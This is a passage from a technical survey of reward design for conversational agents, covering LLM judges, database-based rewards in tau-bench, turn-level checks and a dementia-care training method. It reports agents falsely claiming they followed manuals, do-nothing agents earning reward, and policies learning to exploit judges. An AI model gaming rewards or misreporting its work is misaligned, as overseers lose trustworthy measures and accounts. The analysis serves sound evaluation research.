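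Such training can easily go wrong, as it did with earlier versions of the judge. The first version almost always left out the crisis flag, which came last in the required output, and its kappa on that flag fell to 0.03. For the second, the researchers repeated every example of a failure three times because failures were rare. But 92 per cent of the failures involved advice or boundaries, so the judge became too harsh on those criteria and worse at ranking replies. Repeating only the rarer kinds of failure fixed much of this.

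A judge trained in this way also inherits whatever its teachers have in common. The psychologist gave the reply to the user with the blades 0 for empathy, but even the strictest of the three teachers gave it 4, so no weighted average of their scores could be 0. To correct this, a developer would need to train the judge directly on expert scores for many such replies.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, tried to train one model to simulate a panel of judges. Several strong models first judged pairs of chatbot answers independently, discussed their disagreements and reached a verdict. The researchers kept about 8,500 discussions whose verdict matched a human label and trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write similar discussions by itself. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts and discussions in which a revised judgement led to the correct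 verdict.

The trained model chose the better answer in 74.5 per cent of pairs on JudgeBench, compared with 67.1 per cent for the best of the other models tested, a 70-billion-parameter model. Further training on 200 to 500 labelled examples from a related field raised this to 77.9 per cent and added 1 to 2.5 points on three other benchmarks. A clinic could plausibly produce a few hundred labels. However, the labels here came from general chat and from questions with known answers, so nobody has shown that the same number would teach a judge to recognise good dementia care.

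Qian and colleagues' judge uses far more tokens than a model that gives only a verdict, because each time it writes out three opinions, any discussion and a final ruling. They describe the cost as that of a single model, which is true of the number of calls but not of the tokens. The judge also showed position bias on JudgeBench, where about 17 per cent of its verdicts were inconsistent when the answers swapped places.

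### Adding checks that need no judge

If part of a reply has a right answer, a program can check it and leave the judge to score the rest. Liu and Liu (2025), in *Enhancing Speech Large Language Models through Reinforced Behavior Alignment*, used a mixed reward of this kind to train a model to answer spoken requests. The reward's verifier compares short answers with a known solution and checks whether the reply followed explicit instructions. A second component rewards the model for giving equivalent answers when different speakers make the same request, or when a speaker hesitates and repeats words. A third rewards reasoning only when it improves the answer.

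They then tested how well each reward matched people's preferences.

| Reward | Correlation with people's preferences | On hesitant speech | Bias towards length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Judge with length control | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| Judge and verifier | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Judge and consistency across speakers | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Full mixed reward | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.08 |

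Adding a verifier may raise the correlation by only 0.05 beyond what controlling for length achieves. The correlation is 0.56 with neither change, 0.61 with the length control alone, and 0.66 with the verifier. The verifier result also has low length bias, which suggests that it includes the length control.

The design also limits what the result means for specialised dialogue. Three annotators compared pairs of replies on 1,000 examples using the criteria in the judge's prompt, so they could detect when the judge misapplied the criteria but not whether the criteria were wrong. Liu and Liu call the annotators qualified experts but do not state their field of expertise or report how often they agreed with one another. The data are not public, and the examples were single replies rather than conversations.

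Many of the examples had answers that a program, the verifier, could check. For open-ended chat, the reward instead depends on an LLM's preference and on consistency. Removing the verifier from training lowered accuracy on spoken multiple-choice questions from 62.8 to 56.6 per cent but barely lowered the consistency of the answers.

In the dementia rubric from the first section, a program could check whether the caregiver named a time when he postponed the tablets, and perhaps count repeated corrections. These checks take almost no compute and would stop a policy from earning points for "we'll do it later", but a program cannot tell whether "two sugars" meant yes.

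The result on hesitant speech may be more useful for care dialogue. There, rewarding consistency raised the correlation more than the verifier did. A developer could write several versions of the same patient's refusal, with different pauses and false starts, and check that the judge gives the caregiver's reply the same score each time. This would expose a judge that was reacting to the hesitations, though it wouldn't show that the score was right.

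### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Most conversations in a training run are probably easy to score, so using the best judge on all of them is wasteful. At the prices above, scoring all 8,000 conversations with Gemma and then rescoring the fifth with the least certain scores with Gemini costs a little over $55, compared with over $184 for using Gemini on all of them.

The saving is only useful if the cheap judge is uncertain when it is wrong. One simple test is to ask it twice and pass on the conversation if the verdicts differ. In the model used by Yang and colleagues, the share of wrong first verdicts that a second one contradicts is

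$$p(1-\rho)$$

Running the same judge twice exposes few of its mistakes. If a judge is right 80 per cent of the time, a second run will be right in 24 per cent of the cases the first got wrong when the correlation between errors is 0.7, and in 4 per cent when it is 0.95. Disagreement between different models is a better sign of a mistake, provided the models don't share the fault that caused it.

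People can review only a small share of the cases. For 6.8 per cent of messages in Keeman and Keeman's study, the three judges disagreed on whether there was a crisis. If the same share of 8,000 conversations went to a clinician who needed five minutes for each, one training pass would take 45 hours of reading. Reviewing single turns would take ten times as many readings.

The numbers are more favourable for monitoring a finished chatbot. Claude flagged a possible crisis in 25 of the 173 rated messages, including 10 of the 12 that the psychologist had flagged. A person who read only Claude's 25 would avoid most of the work but miss two of the psychologist's 12. With so few crises, the true miss rate could be much higher or lower.

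During training, a policy can learn any habit that the weaker judge confidently overrates, because those conversations never reach the stronger judge. A developer should therefore also send the stronger judge a random sample of the confident verdicts. If it often overturns them, the weaker judge is no longer safe to use as the reward.

### Long conversations

A fault in one turn may be harder to notice in a long transcript. To test this, Tang and colleagues built pairs of conversations about documents in machine learning, biomedicine and finance, and planted a single flaw in one turn of one conversation in each pair. The judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation and identifies both the faulty turn and the type of flaw.

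Judges easily spotted invented answers and needless refusals. They had most trouble when the assistant guessed what the user meant instead of asking, which is an important failure in a medical consultation. Weaker judges tended to label every flaw as evasion. The labels are imperfect. An LLM planted the flaws, and when the researchers audited 120 pairs, they found 17 ambiguous or wrong. Most of those 17 were among the hardest pairs, so the published set leaves out the hardest 5 per cent.

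Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, measure the effect of length more directly. Their benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, contains 1,171 pairs of trajectories in which an assistant uses software tools, and the judge chooses the better one in each pair. Across all the judges and reward models, accuracy fell from 61.0 per cent on trajectories of 21 to 30 turns to 57.5 per cent on longer ones. The table lists LLM judges and trained reward models separately.

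| Turns | LLM judges | Trained reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| More than 30 | 65.8% | 52.0% |

Beyond 30 turns, the trained reward models' accuracy fell almost to chance, while the LLM judges did slightly better than at 21 to 30 turns. A 30-turn limit would therefore be a poor rule for LLM judges. Their accuracy fell sharply only on very long text, with several scoring below chance when the two trajectories together exceeded 32,000 tokens. Few pairs can have been that long, because even in the longest category the average trajectory had about 6,500 tokens.

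The errors are more worrying than the averages. Judges often overlooked a safety violation at the end of a conversation if the assistant had been helpful until then. They also rewarded assistants for completing the original plan after the user had changed the request. A judge that makes the same errors might approve of a caregiver who is patient for twelve turns and then hands a woman the tablets she has just refused. Wang and colleagues used LLMs to label the pairs. Two people who checked a sample agreed well with each other (kappa 0.71 to 0.86), but that figure does not measure how often they agreed with the LLMs' labels.

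At 150 tokens per exchange, a care conversation would reach the 32,000-token limit only after more than 200 exchanges. The limit matters more if the judge also needs the patient's history. If a therapy session takes 10,000 tokens, four sessions would exceed it, and the judge could miss that a widower said months ago that he kept going only for his dog. A summary of the earlier sessions would be much shorter, but it would help in this case only if it included that remark.

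## When can the reward be read from a record that the conversation changes?

When a customer-service agent cancels a booking, it changes an entry in a database, and a program can check that entry without interpreting the conversation. The result doesn't depend on the transcript's length, the agent's tone or the agent's own account of what it did. Such accounts are unreliable. In *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), which tests whether agents can follow long workplace manuals, nearly every failed run ended with the agent confidently claiming that it had followed the manual.

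A state-based reward is one that a program computes from a record that the conversation changes. It is an option when the purpose of the conversation is to change that record and someone can specify the correct result in advance.

### Comparing the final database with the required one

The best-known example is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). In Li's study, the τ-bench database showed that GPT-6 Sol had ranked two agents in the wrong order. The benchmark simulates two businesses, a shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. Each business has a database, tools that read or change it, and written rules for the agent. An LLM plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see.

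In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she has to choose, she wants whichever option saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent should therefore return the bottle and tell her that the two options would save $54.04 and $41.64. The reward is

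$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

Here *r*_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the required one, and *r*_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required text, in this case "54.04" and "41.64". Otherwise each is 0. The required database is the original data with the task writer's list of correct changes applied.

The agent can look up the order before or after asking for the customer's postcode, mention the exchange first, or read ten irrelevant records. None of this changes the database, so all these sequences get the same reward. A program that compared the agent's steps with a reference conversation would give most of them a lower score.

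The drawback is that each task can have only one correct final database. If the customer has no preference about which card gets the refund, two equally good conversations could end with different databases. Yao and colleagues therefore rewrote the customers' instructions until only one outcome was possible. They ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked the tasks where it rarely or never succeeded.

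This still takes human judgement, but once per task instead of once per conversation. In the earlier example of 1,000 scenarios with eight trajectories each, people would specify 1,000 results, which the developer could reuse in every pass.

The comparison also adds no noise of its own, so any variation between attempts at a task comes from the agent and the simulated customer. Yao and colleagues use this to measure consistency. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts, they estimate the chance that *k* attempts would all succeed as

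$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts has a pass^1 of 75 per cent but a pass^2 of 54 per cent. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61 per cent of single attempts at the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was about 25 per cent.

### Where the benchmarks stand

Victor Barres, one of the developers of tau-bench's successors, dates tau2-bench to June 2025 and tau3-bench to March 2026. Tau2-bench added a telecoms company whose customers must do some steps themselves because the agent has no access to the tools needed for them (*PolicyGuide*, 2026). Tau3-bench added spoken conversations and tasks that require searching a company's documents, and corrected many of the older tasks.

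The newer tasks are much harder. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports results that put the best agent's first-attempt success rate on the banking tasks at roughly 37 per cent. Those tests included Claude Opus 4.7, and newer models may do better.

In the spoken version, *τ-Voice*, an agent that mishears a date will usually enter the wrong date in the booking, so nobody has to judge from a transcript whether it understood a hesitant caller. According to Barres, voice agents took about eight months to close most of the gap to text models that do not use step-by-step reasoning.

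The latest version, *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), has a coding agent build a complete customer-service agent from a company's records, then tests the result on new simulated customers. A reference agent written by experts scores 82.2 per cent.

Most of these tasks involve shops, airlines, phones and banks. *LedgerAgent* (2026) uses a telehealth domain from a related benchmark, tau-Trait, with the same kind of tools and records. A program can use these records to check whether an agent booked the right appointment, but not whether the patient understood the advice.

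### How much better is a database than a judge?

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared the two methods directly. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini acted as agents in 2,160 conversations on tau2-bench's airline and shop tasks. Two people labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing the required database or any automatic verdict. The table shows how well each method separated correctly handled requests from the rest, using rates calculated from Im's published figures.

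| Method | True acceptance rate | False acceptance rate | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database comparison | 80% | 16% | 0.64 |
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 97% | 92% | 0.04 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the company's rules | 100% | 88% | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 77% | 30% | 0.46 |
| Was a change expected, and did one happen? | 97% | 50% | 0.47 |

GPT-4.1 mini passed nearly every conversation, good or bad, and gave the same verdict twice on 98.2 per cent of them. In 11 of the 120 conversations, the agent made a change that the company's rules forbade, such as cancelling a ticket that the customer was not entitled to cancel. GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 6, while the database comparison flagged all 11. When GPT-5.6 Sol also had the rules in its prompt, it flagged all 11 but rejected 40 of the 55 conversations that were correct in every respect.

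*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains why such mistakes are hard to see in a transcript. If an airline's cancellation tool checks only that the reservation exists, it will carry out a cancellation that the fare rules forbid without an error message, and the conversation will end politely. If the tool also checked the fare rules, it would reject the request and leave the database unchanged.

The check in the last row of the table needs only one fact about each task, whether the agent should change anything. It did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol and also caught all 11 forbidden changes. A company that cannot specify a full database for every request could probably still say which types of request should lead to a change. But the check passes half of the failures, mostly because it cannot distinguish a correct change from an incorrect one.

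These results come from only 120 conversations, and Im was one of the two annotators. The annotators' kappa on whether the agent had handled the request correctly was 0.69, so some of the errors attributed to the database may be the annotators' own.

### Who decides what the database should contain?

The database comparison rejected about a fifth of the conversations that the annotators considered correct. One possible reason is that the required result is sometimes wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a customer who cancels two reservations and asks what her other flights cost in total. They cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly told her $708. The final database was also correct, but the agent failed because the task required the text "1628".

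*Soteria* (2026), which presents a system for enforcing rules on agents, seems to discuss the same task, because the reservation numbers match. There, the agent upgraded one ticket to business class so that the customer could cancel it, and the database comparison gave the agent full credit. *Soteria* calls the upgrade a workaround that the airline's rules do not permit, whereas *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* treats it as part of the customer's request. The database could hardly have matched unless the task writer had also accepted the upgrade.

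Such disagreements are fairly common. According to *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), tau3-bench revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven in which that study had found loopholes or conflicts in the rules. Two tasks depend on the same ambiguous clause, but the revised answers allow a workaround in one and forbid it in the other. The developers changed the customers' instructions to match these answers and left the clause unchanged. An agent trained on both tasks would have no consistent reading of the rule to learn.

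A wrong answer in the database is easier to find and fix than a judge's bias, because it affects one task and gives the same result every time. But until somebody fixes it, training will reward the wrong behaviour in every conversation on that task.

### Checking the record after every turn

*SAGE* (State-Grounded, Abstention-Aware Evaluation) checks the record after each turn to find out which turn went wrong (Khoury, Lin and Mishra, 2026).

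It starts from a workflow specification, which lists the fields in the record, the fields that a booking requires, the order in which the agent may ask for them, and the condition for confirming. After each turn, a program compares the record before and after:

$$\Delta_t = \{(f,\ s_{t-1}[f],\ s_t[f]) : s_{t-1}[f] \neq s_t[f]\}$$

Here *s*_t is the record after turn *t*, *f* is a field, and Δ_t lists every changed field with its old and new values.

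In the paper's main example, a customer asks for a booking in Oxford and gives the number of people. The agent replies fluently but confirms a booking in Cambridge and doesn't record the number. A judge that reads only the transcript may accept this turn. SAGE finds three of the four types of failure it looks for.

| Failure | What it means | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported value | The agent records something that the conversation does not support | Cambridge |
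| Ignored user value | The user gives a value, but the agent does not record it | The number of people |
| Premature confirmation | The agent confirms before the conditions are met | It confirms with a required field empty |
| Wrong next field | The agent asks for a field that the workflow does not yet allow | None |

A program turns these types into specific yes-or-no questions about the turn, such as whether the customer's words support "Cambridge" as the destination. Fixed rules answer most of the questions about the other three failures. The rules return no answer if they cannot settle a question, for instance because the specification leaves the order of two fields open.

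A small entailment model handles questions about meaning. It estimates whether one text supports, contradicts or says nothing about another, and has about 184 million parameters, far fewer than a typical LLM. Its decision depends on the margin

$$m = p(\text{support}) - p(\text{contradiction})$$

and it abstains if *m* is between −0.20 and 0.20. If the probabilities for Cambridge were 0.03 and 0.90, *m* would be −0.87 and the model would report an unsupported value.

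An LLM can then answer the remaining questions. It sees only the question and the relevant words, and it may also abstain. A turn fails if it has even one confirmed failure. It passes if every question has an answer and no failure is found. All other turns are undecided, although the main results count them as acceptable.

### How well does SAGE work?

To test SAGE, Khoury and colleagues planted failures in about half of roughly 1,000 turns from existing dialogue collections. They recommend the version without the LLM, which they call SAGE-Core. The table compares F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged turns that are faulty) and recall (the share of faulty turns that are flagged). A perfect score is 1.

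| Test conversations | SAGE-Core | Best GPT-4.1 judge | Best GPT-4.1 mini judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ bookings, all four failures | 0.866 | 0.797 | 0.759 |
| MultiWOZ bookings, unsupported values only | 0.920 | 0.923 | 0.901 |
| Schema-Guided Dialogue, 37 workflows | 0.864 | 0.789 | 0.859 |
| ABCD customer service, unsupported values only | 0.929 | 0.873 | 0.777 |

SAGE-Core matched or beat the GPT-4.1 judges on all four sets, but only its lead on Schema-Guided Dialogue was still statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. Adding the LLM lowered the score on every set.

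SAGE-Core makes no paid calls and takes about 0.03 seconds per turn on a laptop. A GPT-4.1 judge that samples six scores per turn costs $4.70 to $8.00 per 1,000 turns and takes about 12 seconds per turn. Scoring the 80,000 turns in the earlier training example would cost roughly $376 to $640 per pass. The cost gap is smaller in the fairest comparison, because on the three sets where SAGE-Core led, the strongest GPT-4.1 judge was a cheaper one that cost $0.83 to $1.74 per 1,000 turns.

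The test is partly circular because, for three of the four failures, the rule that detects the fault is the same rule that the researchers used to plant it. For example, a premature confirmation is defined as a confirmation with a required field empty, which is what SAGE checks for. The test for unsupported values is more independent, since the entailment model came from elsewhere, but the planted values were still ones that such a model could detect.

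The ranking also depends on how common faults are. On the first MultiWOZ set, SAGE-Core wrongly flagged about 14 of the 124 sound turns, and the six-sample judge about 3. If only 5 per cent of turns were faulty, the same error rates would give SAGE-Core an F1 of about 0.42 and the judge about 0.62. These counts are too small for a precise estimate, but SAGE-Core's lead might not hold in ordinary conversations, where most turns are sound.

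Two people then labelled 200 of the turns without knowing where the planted faults were, and they agreed on 194. Against their labels, the best LLM judge had an F1 of 0.904 and SAGE-Core had 0.825. Nearly all of the difference came from turns where the planted fault was an ignored user value. The annotators considered only 1 of 30 such turns a failure, though they agreed with the planted label on all 14 premature confirmations and 95 per cent of unsupported values. Without the ignored values, the two were nearly equal, with the judge at 0.920 and SAGE-Core at 0.909.

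The annotators could see the record, but they may not have checked it field by field, or they may have thought the agent could still fill in the missing values later. If they overlooked the missing values, SAGE was right and the human labels are a poor standard. The test cannot settle this, because the transcripts are fixed and nobody can see whether the missing value would have led to a wrong booking.

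Khoury and colleagues found that showing the record to an LLM judge often made the judge worse. On unsupported values, the six-sample GPT-4.1 judge's F1 fell from 0.923 to 0.834 because it missed more faults. They suggest that the judge checked the reply against the new record instead of against what the customer had said. If the reply and the record both contain "Cambridge", they match even if the customer never mentioned it. However, the record raised GPT-4.1 mini's score on Schema-Guided Dialogue from 0.789 to 0.859.

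Someone has to write the workflow specification for SAGE, and the wording affects SAGE's results. When the researchers paraphrased the field names in Schema-Guided Dialogue, SAGE-Core's F1 fell from 0.864 to 0.628, and the six-sample judge's F1 fell further, from 0.784 to 0.498. SAGE is also unsuitable for open-ended conversation, where no list of required fields exists.

### When an LLM infers the record

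Building a realistic database and its tools takes a lot of work. The developers of one benchmark, AppWorld, needed 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code, according to *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026). The paper's alternative, developed at PayPal, uses no database.

In proxy-state evaluation, a scenario writer describes the customer's goal, the initial facts and the expected final state. LLMs simulate the customer and the tools. After each tool call, another LLM, the state tracker, reads the whole history and writes down what the database would now contain. For example, if the agent asks to add $200 to a balance, the tracker should record the higher balance only if the simulated tool reports success. At the end, an LLM judge compares this inferred state and the agent's messages with the scenario.

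The state tracker was right in 92 per cent of 50 transitions that three people checked. With so small a sample, the true figure could be from about 81 to 97 per cent. Because the tracker infers the state from the full history each time, one mistake does not automatically carry over to the next step. But the simulated tools use the inferred state, so a mistake can change what they return to the agent.

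The final verdict also requires judgement. Chuang and colleagues report agreement above 90 per cent between people and their LLM judges, which seems to be an average over three questions. Agreement among two experts and the judge was only 82.7 per cent on the question that matters for the reward, whether the agent had achieved the customer's goal.

Replacing the judge with Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered the scores of five agents by 5 to 12 points but did not change their order, which is encouraging for GRPO, where only relative scores matter. However, the measured benefit of fine-tuning one agent on successful conversations rose from 11.7 points with the original judge to 18.1 with Gemini. With a real database, the choice of judge would not affect whether the required change had happened.

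Proxy-state evaluation may still be better than asking a judge whether a conversation went well, because the judge gets an explicit expected result, as with the medical judges that had the correct diagnosis in their prompts. But it still relies on an LLM judge, even with a good rubric, and training could exploit it in the same ways as other LLM judges. For instance, a policy might learn to phrase its requests so that the simulated tool reports success when a real one would return an error.

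### What the final record leaves out

An agent can reach the correct final database without following the right procedure. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the shop's rules by returning an item without asking the customer to confirm, and still earn full reward. Im cites a study by Rabinovich and colleagues in which 8 to 17 per cent of the changes agents made on tau2-bench's airline tasks broke a rule even though the final database was correct.

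In Im's study, the database comparison matched human judgements of whether the agent had followed the rules 65 per cent of the time. Assuming that every agent had followed them would have matched 69 per cent of the time. The LLM judges did no better, and the human annotators often disagreed with each other, with a kappa of only 0.31.

Developers can add checks on the log of the agent's actions, which records their order. A program can easily confirm that the agent looked up the fare conditions before it cancelled a ticket, but it cannot determine whether a customer's vague reply was consent.

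Extra checks can also introduce new faults. Im had an LLM verify each change before the agent made it, and the number of forbidden changes did not fall significantly. In one conversation, the verifier rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because it could not confirm that the order was still pending. That information began at character 950 of a message, but the program gave the verifier only the first 800 characters.

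The final record also may not show harm done during the conversation. If an agent changes a delivery address by mistake and then changes it back, the database may end up correct even if a parcel has already gone to the wrong house. An agent that tells one customer about another's orders does harm without changing any entry.

The record also doesn't show how the agent treated the customer. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that a final-state reward ignores efficiency and the quality of the interaction, and that most tau-bench tasks leave the optional extra checks out of the main reward. In *ToolTurns*, Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) found that scores for task success and dialogue quality can rank models very differently. This is only indirect evidence about databases, because the benchmark's 1,827 tools share no common record and LLM judges supplied nearly all of both scores.

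In care, how a caregiver does something may matter more than the recorded result. A medication chart would have the same entry whether the caregiver waited until a woman with dementia was ready to take her tablets or frightened her into taking them.

### Earning the reward by doing nothing

On some tau-bench tasks, the right response is to refuse, so the database should stay unchanged. If such a task requires no particular text either, an agent can pass without doing anything. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of a customer who wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket and explain why it must refuse, but an agent that ends the conversation immediately gets the same reward.

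The study tested two deliberately useless agents, one that did nothing and one that printed all the data.

| Agent | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38% | 6.0% |
| Prints all the data | 40% | 9.6% |

The second agent does slightly better because its output happens to contain some of the required text. That output would also be a serious privacy breach in a real company, but the reward does not penalise it.

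Because an agent that does nothing scores 38 per cent, a score of 40 per cent on these tasks is not evidence of much skill. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested models on 50 public airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54 per cent, but GPT-5 with medium reasoning scored 30 and GPT-4.1 scored 16, both lower than the agent that does nothing. The leaderboard used a general-purpose agent program, which probably lowered the scores, and these are 2025 models.

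In training, this reward could teach a weak policy to leave the database alone, which would be a worse problem than a misleading score. Suppose the policy makes a change in half of its conversations and always gets it wrong. On the 31 airline tasks where doing nothing fails, every conversation scores 0, so the policy learns nothing from them under GRPO. On the other 19, the conversations without a change score 1 and the rest score 0, giving advantages of +1 and −1, so every update would favour making no change.

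A developer could reduce this risk by pairing each refusal task with a nearly identical one where the customer is entitled to the change. An agent that did nothing would then score at most 50 per cent on the pairs. GRPO can reinforce success on the second kind of task only if the policy already succeeds occasionally, so the policy may need some training on good examples first.

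## Can the reward be read from changes in a person's condition?

To compute a reward from a patient's condition, a developer first has to turn the patient's behaviour into numbers, because fear isn't recorded automatically the way changes in a booking system are. Song and colleagues do this with a simulated patient. Their method, T²-GRPO (Turn-Trajectory GRPO, June 2026), rewards each of the caregiver's replies for reducing the patient's distress and resistance. It also uses an LLM judge's scores for the whole conversation, so it only partly replaces the judge.

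### From behaviour to tiers

DemMA, a language model trained on dementia dialogues, plays the patient, and its weights stay fixed while the caregiver policy learns. After each reply from the caregiver, DemMA writes the patient's words and adds labels for her behaviour, such as "sighing" or "pushing caregiver away". There are 34 labels, 24 for distress and 10 for resistance to care. A program then converts them into two tiers from 0 to 3. The distress tier after turn *t* is

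$$D_t = \operatorname{clip}(3n_{\text{severe}} + n_{\text{moderate}} - n_{\text{positive}} + k,\ 0,\ 3)$$

Each *n* is the number of labels of that kind. Crying, groaning in pain and covering the ears are severe. Eighteen labels, such as frowning and pacing, are moderate, and three, such as smiling, are positive. The term *k* is 1 if the patient uses a phrase such as "go away" or "I don't want". The clip sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 3 to 3.

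For resistance, the program takes the highest tier that applies.

| Resistance tier | What the program looks for |
|---|---|
| 3 | Pushing the caregiver away, throwing objects, slapping the table |
| 2 | Shaking the head, or words of refusal |
| 1 | Stepping back, freezing mid-step, saying "um", several seconds of silence |
| 0 | Nodding, holding the caregiver's hand, or none of the above |

Song and colleagues took these categories from clinical scales for pain, emotion, agitation and resistance to care. The program takes almost no compute to run and always gives the same tiers for the same labels and words. However, it fixes one interpretation of ambiguous behaviour in advance. "Standing up" adds a point of distress, although in a fifth of the scenarios the caregiver's task is to get the patient to move. A woman who says "um" while she looks for a word counts as resisting, and one who repeats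 herself counts as distressed. At the end of the conversation about tea, the woman smooths her sleeve, and the nearest label is "fiddling with clothing", which counts as a sign of distress.

The rules also miss indirect speech. "My husband does those" is a refusal, but it contains none of the listed distress phrases and probably no word of refusal. The program therefore records resistance only if the simulator, DemMA, adds a label such as "shaking head".

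### From tiers to advantages

Each reply earns the drop in each tier that follows it:

$$r^D_t = D_{t-1} - D_t \qquad\qquad r^R_t = R_{t-1} - R_t$$

A reply earns 2 points if distress falls from 3 to 1 and loses 1 point if it rises from 1 to 2. Song and colleagues scored changes in distress rather than its level so that a caregiver would not lose points for starting with a patient who was already upset.

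An LLM judge also gives each conversation three scores. The first is the outcome score from 0 to 8 described in the first section. The second, also from 0 to 8, rates how the caregiver behaved. The caregiver gains points for respect and honesty about uncertainty, for example, and loses 3 points for confirming a false belief without good reason. The third, from 0 to 4, rates the patient's distress and resistance in the final three turns.

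Ordinary GRPO would add all these numbers together before normalising them. A conversation with 8 for outcome and 2 for behaviour would then look the same as one with 5 for each. Scores with a wide spread would also dominate, and Song and colleagues estimate that the turn rewards would supply less than 10 per cent of the final advantage. T²-GRPO instead ranks each kind of reward separately. If *n* conversations are compared, a reward *x* becomes

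$$C(x) = 2 \cdot \frac{\operatorname{rank}(x) - 1}{n - 1} - 1$$

This is the centred rank. The lowest reward gets −1, the highest gets +1, and tied rewards share their average rank. The program compares the judge's scores across all ten conversations in a group, and the turn rewards across replies at the same position, such as all the third replies. The advantage of turn *t* in conversation *i* is the sum

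$$A_{i,t} = \sum_{k \in \{\text{outcome, behaviour, ending}\}} C(R^k_i) + \alpha \sum_{k \in \{D, R\}} C(r^k_{i,t})$$

with α set to 1. The judge's part is the same for every turn in a conversation, and the tier part differs from turn to turn. A separate call to the judge checks for serious safety violations, such as letting a patient take a second dose. If it finds one, every turn in that conversation gets an advantage of −16 instead. This is the safety veto.

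### Two patients who end equally calm

Suppose two conversations each start with a severely distressed patient and contain three replies. Her distress goes 3, 2, 2, 1 in conversation A and 3, 1, 3, 1 in conversation B. The table gives the reward for each reply and its centred rank if these two conversations are the whole group.

| Reply | Reward in A | Reward in B | Rank in A | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
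| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 | +1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | −1 | +1 |

The rewards add up to 2 in both conversations, because every tier except the first and last cancels out:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (D_{t-1} - D_t) = D_0 - D_T$$

The total therefore doesn't reflect the relapse in B. The turn rewards differ only in timing, but that timing determines which reply is penalised. Suppose that in B the caregiver first says, "Your husband will be here in a minute." The patient calms down at once, then becomes frantic when he does not come. T²-GRPO credits each reply only with the change that immediately follows it, so the false promise gets 2 points and the next reply, which may have been good, loses 2. If each reply also received all later rewards, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the first reply would get 2 points in both conversations.

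Ranking also breaks the tie between the totals in favour of the relapse. A relapse gets only one bad rank, however severe it is, and leaves room for a large recovery afterwards. This matters less in a group of ten where most replies change nothing, because the relapse and the recovery then get roughly opposite ranks.

A more general problem is that a calm patient cannot become calmer. Suppose one caregiver calms the patient immediately (distress scores of 3, 0, 0, 0) and another takes three replies (3, 2, 1, 0). The faster caregiver ranks higher on the first reply but lower on the other two, because there is no distress left to reduce. *SocialRL* (2026), which trains models for social dialogue, identifies a related weakness in GRPO. GRPO compares conversations with a group average that ignores the state each one has reached, which adds noise that builds up over a long dialogue. Proximal Policy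 Optimization (PPO), an older training method, avoids this by learning to estimate how well a conversation is likely to go from its current state.

### Does the reward change which policy is best?

Song and colleagues argue that their turn rewards, before ranking, don't change which policy is best. They rely on a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). If every state *s* has a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, a developer can add a reward for each change in potential without changing which policy is best. This method, called potential-based shaping, can speed up learning because the policy gets feedback before the final result. If Φ is minus the distress tier, the change in potential equals the drop in distress.

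The theorem needs an extra condition when conversations end. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what shaping adds to the total reward *U* of an episode with *N* steps. Without discounting of later rewards, the result is

$$U_{\text{shaped}} = U + \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential is the same whatever the policy does, so only the final potential can affect the choice between policies, because the policy influences where the episode ends. In Grześ's example, one ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Shaping adds the potential to the reward, giving totals of 1,000 and 110, so the worse ending looks better. To restore the guarantee, Grześ sets the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including when it reaches a step limit. Any other fixed value would also work.

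T²-GRPO does not hold the final potential constant across conversations. Suppose two conversations start at distress tier 3. In one, the woman takes her tablets but is still upset (tier 2), and the judge's three scores add up to 15. In the other, she is calm (tier 0) but has not taken them, and the scores add up to 14. Adding the drops in distress gives 16 and 17, so the second conversation now scores higher. The claim that the shaping cannot change the best policy is therefore wrong for these rewards, even before ranking.

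Fixing the final potential would make the claim true but remove much of the reward's purpose. With a final potential of zero, the drops in every conversation would add up to the starting tier, whether the patient ended it calm or in tears. The turn rewards could then help the policy learn faster, but they could not steer it towards calmer endings. Song and colleagues presumably want that effect, but the judge's scores already cover the patient's final state and take off points for distress at the end, so the turn rewards count the same thing again.

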